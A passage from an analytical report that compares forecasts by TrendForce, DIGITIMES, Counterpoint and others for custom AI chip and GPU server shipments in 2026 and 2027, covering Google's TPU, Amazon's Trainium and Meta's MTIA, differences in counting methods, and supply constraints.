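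Marvell's position is harder to judge. TrendForce says it won its first custom chip order from Amazon's cloud division in 2021, and its work on Trainium 2 is well established. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists Marvell as Amazon's partner on Trainium and estimates that Broadcom and Marvell together control roughly 95% of the custom AI chip co-design market. That estimate seems inconsistent with Alchip's large part in Trainium 3 and MediaTek's TPU orders, unless it mainly reflects older chips. Trainium shipments could grow in 2026 and 2027 without much benefit to Marvell.

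### Meta: a late chip and a larger forecast for 2027

TrendForce's early forecasts for Meta were ambitious. In June 2025, it forecast one million AI ASICs for Meta in 2026 and expected Meta to "take over" from Amazon, which led in 2025. This forecast appears in a heading on the public contents page of its paid report, *AI ASIC Market Outlook* (2025). "Take over" probably refers to the fastest growth rather than the most chips, because TrendForce has consistently put Google first in volume. In October, TrendForce expected Meta's total ASIC shipments to double in 2026 with the launch of MTIA v3, which adds HBM.

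Amazon was expected to grow by about 20% and Google by more than 40%, so ASIC servers as a whole could reach the forecast 44.6% growth only if TPU growth was well above 40% or if Meta and the Chinese companies grew much faster than Amazon.

By February, TrendForce was less confident. It forecast that GPUs would make up over 80% of Meta's AI servers in 2026, and cited supply-chain sources who said that difficulties in tuning MTIA's software and hardware to work together could keep shipments below initial expectations. TrendForce did not describe the difficulties. In general, a new AI chip needs software that translates models into instructions it can run efficiently, and engineers often have to rewrite parts of the models too. Until they finish, the chip may do less work per dollar than a GPU, so its owner has little reason to install many of them.

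Broadcom disputed reports that the programme was in trouble. On an earnings call in March, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said MTIA's roadmap was "alive and well" and that Broadcom was already shipping the chips, according to CNBC coverage cited by TrendForce. Tan has an interest in reassuring investors, but he and TrendForce could both have been right, because Broadcom can deliver working chips while Meta's engineers are still getting the software ready. In April, TrendForce slightly lowered its forecast for the ASIC share of the 2026 market, citing delays to Meta's chip.

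Packaging may limit MTIA-3 as well. Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, reported that the chip is so large that TSMC can package only eight per wafer, so packaging 100,000 chips would take at least 12,500 wafers. The newspaper said Meta turned to GUC because of this difficulty.

TrendForce expects Meta to significantly accelerate deployment of its own ASICs in 2027 to lower costs and run inference more efficiently. In March 2026, Meta announced plans to deploy four chips, the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, by the end of 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026). IEEE ComSoc reports that the MTIA 300 entered production in mid-2026 and that Broadcom's partnership with Meta runs through 2029.

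There are reasons for caution about the 2027 forecast. Meta plans to deploy its most advanced chip, the MTIA 500, at scale only late that year, so most of that chip's volume would probably come in 2028 even if everything goes well. Introducing a new chip roughly every six months also gives Meta's engineers less time to tune the software for each one. Because Meta ships few ASICs now, its shipments could double again and ASICs would still be a small share of the chips in its data centres.

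Meta might also buy custom ASICs from Google. According to TrendForce, The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was in talks to install TPUs in its own data centres from 2027 and might rent some through Google Cloud as early as 2026. TPUs at Meta would add to the worldwide ASIC share, but they would not count as the "proprietary" chips in TrendForce's forecast for Meta. They could also reduce the number of MTIA chips Meta needs. Broadcom works on both the TPU and MTIA, so it could lose MTIA orders and gain TPU orders.

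The forecasts in the table are TrendForce's. It has not published 2027 growth rates for these companies in its free releases.

| Chip | Design partners | 2026 forecast | 2027 outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom (Ironwood and, according to Kuo, TPU 8i); MediaTek (TPU 8t, according to Kuo) | Shipments up more than 40% (October 2025); TPUs in nearly 78% of Google's AI servers (February 2026) | Continued rapid growth; percentage not published |
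| Amazon Trainium | Marvell (Trainium 2); Alchip and Marvell (Trainium 3, division of work not published) | ASIC shipments up about 20% (October 2025); GPUs in nearly 60% of Amazon's AI servers (February 2026) | Further growth; percentage not published |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom; GUC (packaging and wafer processing for MTIA-3, according to Commercial Times) | ASIC shipments to double (October 2025), later at risk from tuning problems, with no new figure published; GPUs in over 80% of Meta's AI servers (February 2026) | Significantly faster deployment; percentage not published |

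## Do other forecasts and company disclosures agree?

Other forecasters also expect custom ASICs to gain on GPUs over the next few years, but DIGITIMES now expects them to gain much faster than TrendForce does. The evidence for 2026 conflicts, and DIGITIMES changed its view during the year.

### The forecasts for 2026

*Google TPU stays strong, Inventec confident for 2026 server outlook* (Lee and Kuo, December 2025) reported a DIGITIMES forecast that shipments of ASIC servers would grow 64.2% in 2026 and those of GPU servers 43.8%. Both rates are far above TrendForce's 44.6% and 16.1%, though both firms expected ASICs to grow faster. DIGITIMES's rates imply a smaller shift toward ASICs, with the number of ASIC servers per GPU server rising by 14% (1.642 / 1.438), compared with 25% at TrendForce's rates (1.446 / 1.161).

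By late October 2026, DIGITIMES instead expected GPU servers to rise to nearly 60% of the market in 2026 and the share of TPU servers to fall, according to Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026). A DIGITIMES analyst explained that Nvidia's GB300 racks had shipped more smoothly than the previous generation, while TPU servers were in short supply and had started from a high base.

In December, DIGITIMES forecast 3.325 million TPUs for 2026, and the growth rates in its October report, *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), imply about 3.4 million, so Google's expected chip volume had hardly changed. The TPU seems to have lost share mainly because GPU shipments were higher than expected. TrendForce, by contrast, still expected the ASIC share to rise in 2026 when it last commented in July.

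### How much do definitions explain?

DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), published on 30 November, forecasts that TPU servers will pass 40% of AI server shipments in 2027 and overtake Nvidia's. TrendForce expects *all* ASICs together to reach nearly 40% only in 2030. Lee's *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (2026) reports that a third Taiwanese forecaster, the Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute (MIC), expects an even larger market in 2027.

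| Forecaster and date | Unit | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, July and August 2026 | AI servers | Nearly 2.8 million, up nearly 31% | Not published |
| DIGITIMES, via Newtalk, October 2026 | AI servers | More than 2.5 million | See next row |
| DIGITIMES, November 2026 | AI servers | See previous row | 4.65 million |
| DIGITIMES, via Newtalk, October 2026 | High-end AI servers (those with HBM) | 2.37 million, up 56% | Not given |
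| MIC, via Lee, September 2026 | AI servers | About 4.6 million (calculated) | 5.4 million, up 17.8% |

The totals for 2027 look similar, but MIC forecasts growth of 18% and DIGITIMES forecasts growth of up to 86%. MIC's figure for 2026 is over 60% higher than TrendForce's. MIC probably uses a broader definition, perhaps one that includes servers with only one or two accelerator cards.

TrendForce's and DIGITIMES's totals for 2026 differ by only about 10%, possibly because DIGITIMES leaves out servers without HBM. They differ more on how many servers use GPUs. If GPU servers are 60% of DIGITIMES's high-end total, there are about 1.4 million of them and 0.95 million others, while TrendForce's shares imply nearly 2 million GPU servers and about 0.76 million ASIC servers. Leaving out servers without HBM would explain DIGITIMES's lower GPU figure, but it should also lower the ASIC figure, not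 raise it. Chinese chips don't seem to explain the difference either, because DIGITIMES assigns 29% of high-end servers to Broadcom's chips and nearly 9% to those of Amazon, Alchip, Google and MediaTek, which leaves only 2% or 3% for Huawei, Marvell and all other suppliers of non-GPU chips.

The two firms may divide racks into servers differently. TrendForce probably counts each tray as a server, judging by rack prices collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an estimate by the bank HSBC of $3 million for a GB300 NVL72 rack and a report that Apple paid $3.7 million to $4 million. At those prices, the $226 billion of NVL72 racks that TrendForce's forecasts imply for 2026 would be roughly 56,000 to 75,000 racks. With 18 trays per rack, that is 1.0 to 1.4 million trays, or 52% to 70% of TrendForce's GPU servers, which fits its statement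 that GB300 systems would drive most shipments. Counting nine servers per rack would give only 26% to 35%.

DIGITIMES and TrendForce may count TPU servers differently. DIGITIMES's forecasts for 2027 imply about four TPUs per server (8.0 million chips in at least 1.86 million servers). If TrendForce counted eight TPUs as one server, the 1.86 million servers would become 0.93 million, and the TPU share would drop from 40% to 25%. A wider definition of "AI server" would matter much less. Adding 400,000 other servers to DIGITIMES's total would lower the TPU share only to 37%, and that share excludes Trainium, MTIA and all Chinese chips.

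If the two firms use the same counting rules, they disagree about the market itself. TrendForce made its 2030 forecast in March, eight months before DIGITIMES published its 2027 outlook, and may have changed its view since.

### Forecasts that count chips

In October, DIGITIMES forecast that shipments of high-end AI chips would grow 64.5% in 2027, to 25.95 million. It expects ASIC shipments to more than double to 15.26 million, about 59% of the total, and pass GPU shipments for the first time. Its growth rates imply an ASIC share of about 46% in 2026, close to the 44% calculated earlier from TrendForce's conference slides and growth rates.

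Nvidia stays ahead of Google in this forecast, with 9.1 million chips to Google's 8.0 million. Google leads in servers in the November forecast, but both forecasts could be right if the average Nvidia server holds more chips than the average TPU server.

In January 2026, Counterpoint Research predicted a slower rise. It expected ASIC shipments for the ten largest companies to triple between 2024 and 2027, or grow 44% a year, and to pass GPU shipments in 2028, when ASIC shipments would exceed 15 million. Its total of over 40 million ASICs for 2024 to 2028 implies roughly 10 million in 2027, if growth is steady until then. DIGITIMES's later forecast for 2027 is about 50% higher. Both firms put Google's share of the ASIC market that year at about 52%.

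Counterpoint also estimates shipments by design partner. In January, it forecast that Broadcom would have 60% of the 2027 market and Marvell 8%. Marvell's shipments would double from 2024 to 2027, but its share would fall from about 12% because the whole market would triple.

In April, Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) forecast that MediaTek would take 26% of the market in 2028, second to Broadcom. MediaTek's volume would rise from about 400,000 chips in 2026 to nearly 5 million, all of them TPUs. These figures imply a total market of about 19 million ASICs in 2028, so Counterpoint had either raised its January forecast of 15 million or meant that number as a minimum.

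Financial analysts are at least as optimistic. They expect MediaTek's AI ASIC revenue to grow twentyfold over the same two years, from NT$69.9 billion to NT$1.4 trillion, according to *MediaTek's AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness* (Ansari, 2026). To reach that, revenue per chip would have to rise by about 60%, unless the analysts are counting on customers besides Google. Counterpoint warns that the volume depends partly on an Intel packaging technology that was still being qualified in April and isn't due to enter mass production until late 2027.

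### How uncertain the chip counts are

Even past shipments are hard to count. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had shipped about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Its evidence came largely from two data-centre sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, where satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested there were about a million chips. To estimate the total from this, Epoch assumed that the sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

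Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million chips had "landed". Epoch AI made a correction on 23 March, according to its *Changelog*. Before the correction, Epoch AI wrote in a note in its chip database that it was "relatively confident" that shipments exceeded 2 million.

The corrected figures still can't confirm TrendForce's forecast that Amazon's ASIC shipments would double in 2025. Epoch estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. It also estimates that Amazon received between 200,000 and 1 million older chips in 2024. If few older chips shipped in 2025, the change in Amazon's total could be anywhere from a 15% fall to a 120% rise.

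Nvidia's shipment numbers are more certain because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model estimated 2.54 million, about 15% too low.

### Comparing the chips by computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second divided by the number for an Nvidia H100. The totals below are sums of its quarterly estimates for 2024. The Amazon row uses the corrected Trainium2 count, and the Nvidia row assumes that one B200 GPU equals about 2.5 H100s.

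| Shipped in 2024 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.8 million | 3.3 million | 0.9 |
| Google (TPU) | 2.2 million | 0.7 million | 0.3 |
| Amazon (Trainium and Inferentia) | 0.5 to 1.3 million | 0.2 to 0.4 million | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Google received 57% as many of its own AI chips as Nvidia sold, but Google's chips had only 22% as much computing power in total. Newer TPUs are much more powerful. Ironwood can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so chip counts from 2026 on should overstate Google's position less. Estimates for past years also depend on the mix of models. In January 2026, Epoch revised its assumptions about which TPUs Google had bought, which raised its estimate of their computing power by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

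Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips sold since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google owns about a quarter of the total, and TPUs make up three-quarters of Google's share, or about 19% of the total. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips account for about 5%. These comparisons are based on chip specifications, and software or memory can make a chip much more or less useful in practice.

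Computing power is also growing much faster than the number of servers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow 31% in 2026. If both are right, the average AI server shipped in 2026 will have nearly twice the computing power of one shipped in 2025.

### What company revenue can test

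Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua. About 93% came from data centres. Demand for GPUs is not weakening, which supports TrendForce's decision to raise its forecast for GPU servers. But if the number of GPU servers rises by about 25%, as TrendForce's later figures imply, most of Nvidia's growth has to come from higher revenue per server. Nvidia could also earn the same revenue with a smaller increase in servers and a larger increase in prices.

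Broadcom's accounts have a similar limitation. Its AI chip revenue rose from $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year to about $20 billion in 2025, but this includes networking chips. Epoch estimates that custom chips brought in about $13 billion of the 2025 total, including about $12 billion from Google. At Epoch's median prices, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the older TPU v6e chips or 1 million Ironwood chips, so an outsider who knows the revenue but not the mix could misjudge the number of chips by a factor of almost three. Marvell's revenue is even less useful for estimating Trainium shipments, because the company reports custom chips together with its optical and networking products for data centres.

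Server revenue and unit shipments can move in opposite directions. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives IDC's results for the second quarter of 2026. Revenue from GPU servers rose 28.1% from a year earlier even though the number of servers fell 10.8%, because the average price rose from about $118,600 to $170,200. Dividing revenue by price gives about 514,000 GPU servers for the quarter. Four quarters at that rate would total just over 2 million, close to TrendForce's total for 2026. But TrendForce expects that total to be well above the previous year's, so shipments in the other quarters would have to grow strongly.

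In the same quarter, revenue from servers with ASICs or FPGAs, which IDC counts together, more than tripled to $27.5 billion. Their share of all accelerated server revenue rose from 11% to 24%. If their prices rose as much as those of GPU servers, the number of servers more than doubled. That would support TrendForce's view that ASICs gained share in 2026 and count against DIGITIMES's, though IDC did not publish unit numbers, and one quarter may not be typical.

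### Supply limits as another explanation

The ASIC share could rise because Nvidia can't deliver enough GPUs, and not only because cloud providers have come to prefer ASICs. According to Epoch, Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation of GPUs, by the end of its July 2026 quarter. In November, *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) reported that supply constraints were affecting Vera Rubin, the system that combines these GPUs with Nvidia's Vera CPU.

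By a rough calculation from DIGITIMES's 2027 chip forecast, the ASIC share would rise from 59% to 61% if a shortage pushed 1 million of Nvidia's GPUs into 2028. Google would then ship almost as many chips as Nvidia, without shipping any more TPUs. A shortage of Nvidia GPUs would have to be much larger to explain why DIGITIMES expects ASICs as a group to pass GPUs. To close that gap, Nvidia would need to ship about 4.6 million more GPUs than forecast, or 50% more.

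Shortages can hold back ASICs too, as DIGITIMES found with TPU servers in 2026. For 2027, it expects tight supplies of HBM, circuit boards and the substrates that connect a chip to its board, which ASICs and GPUs both need. In its November forecast, it warned that a lack of electricity has left North American data centres with a large stock of unfinished projects. Cloud providers may therefore receive servers they can't yet switch on, and might delay further orders of both ASIC and GPU servers. If Rubin shortages are the main reason for a higher ASIC share in 2027, Nvidia should regain some share once supply improves.
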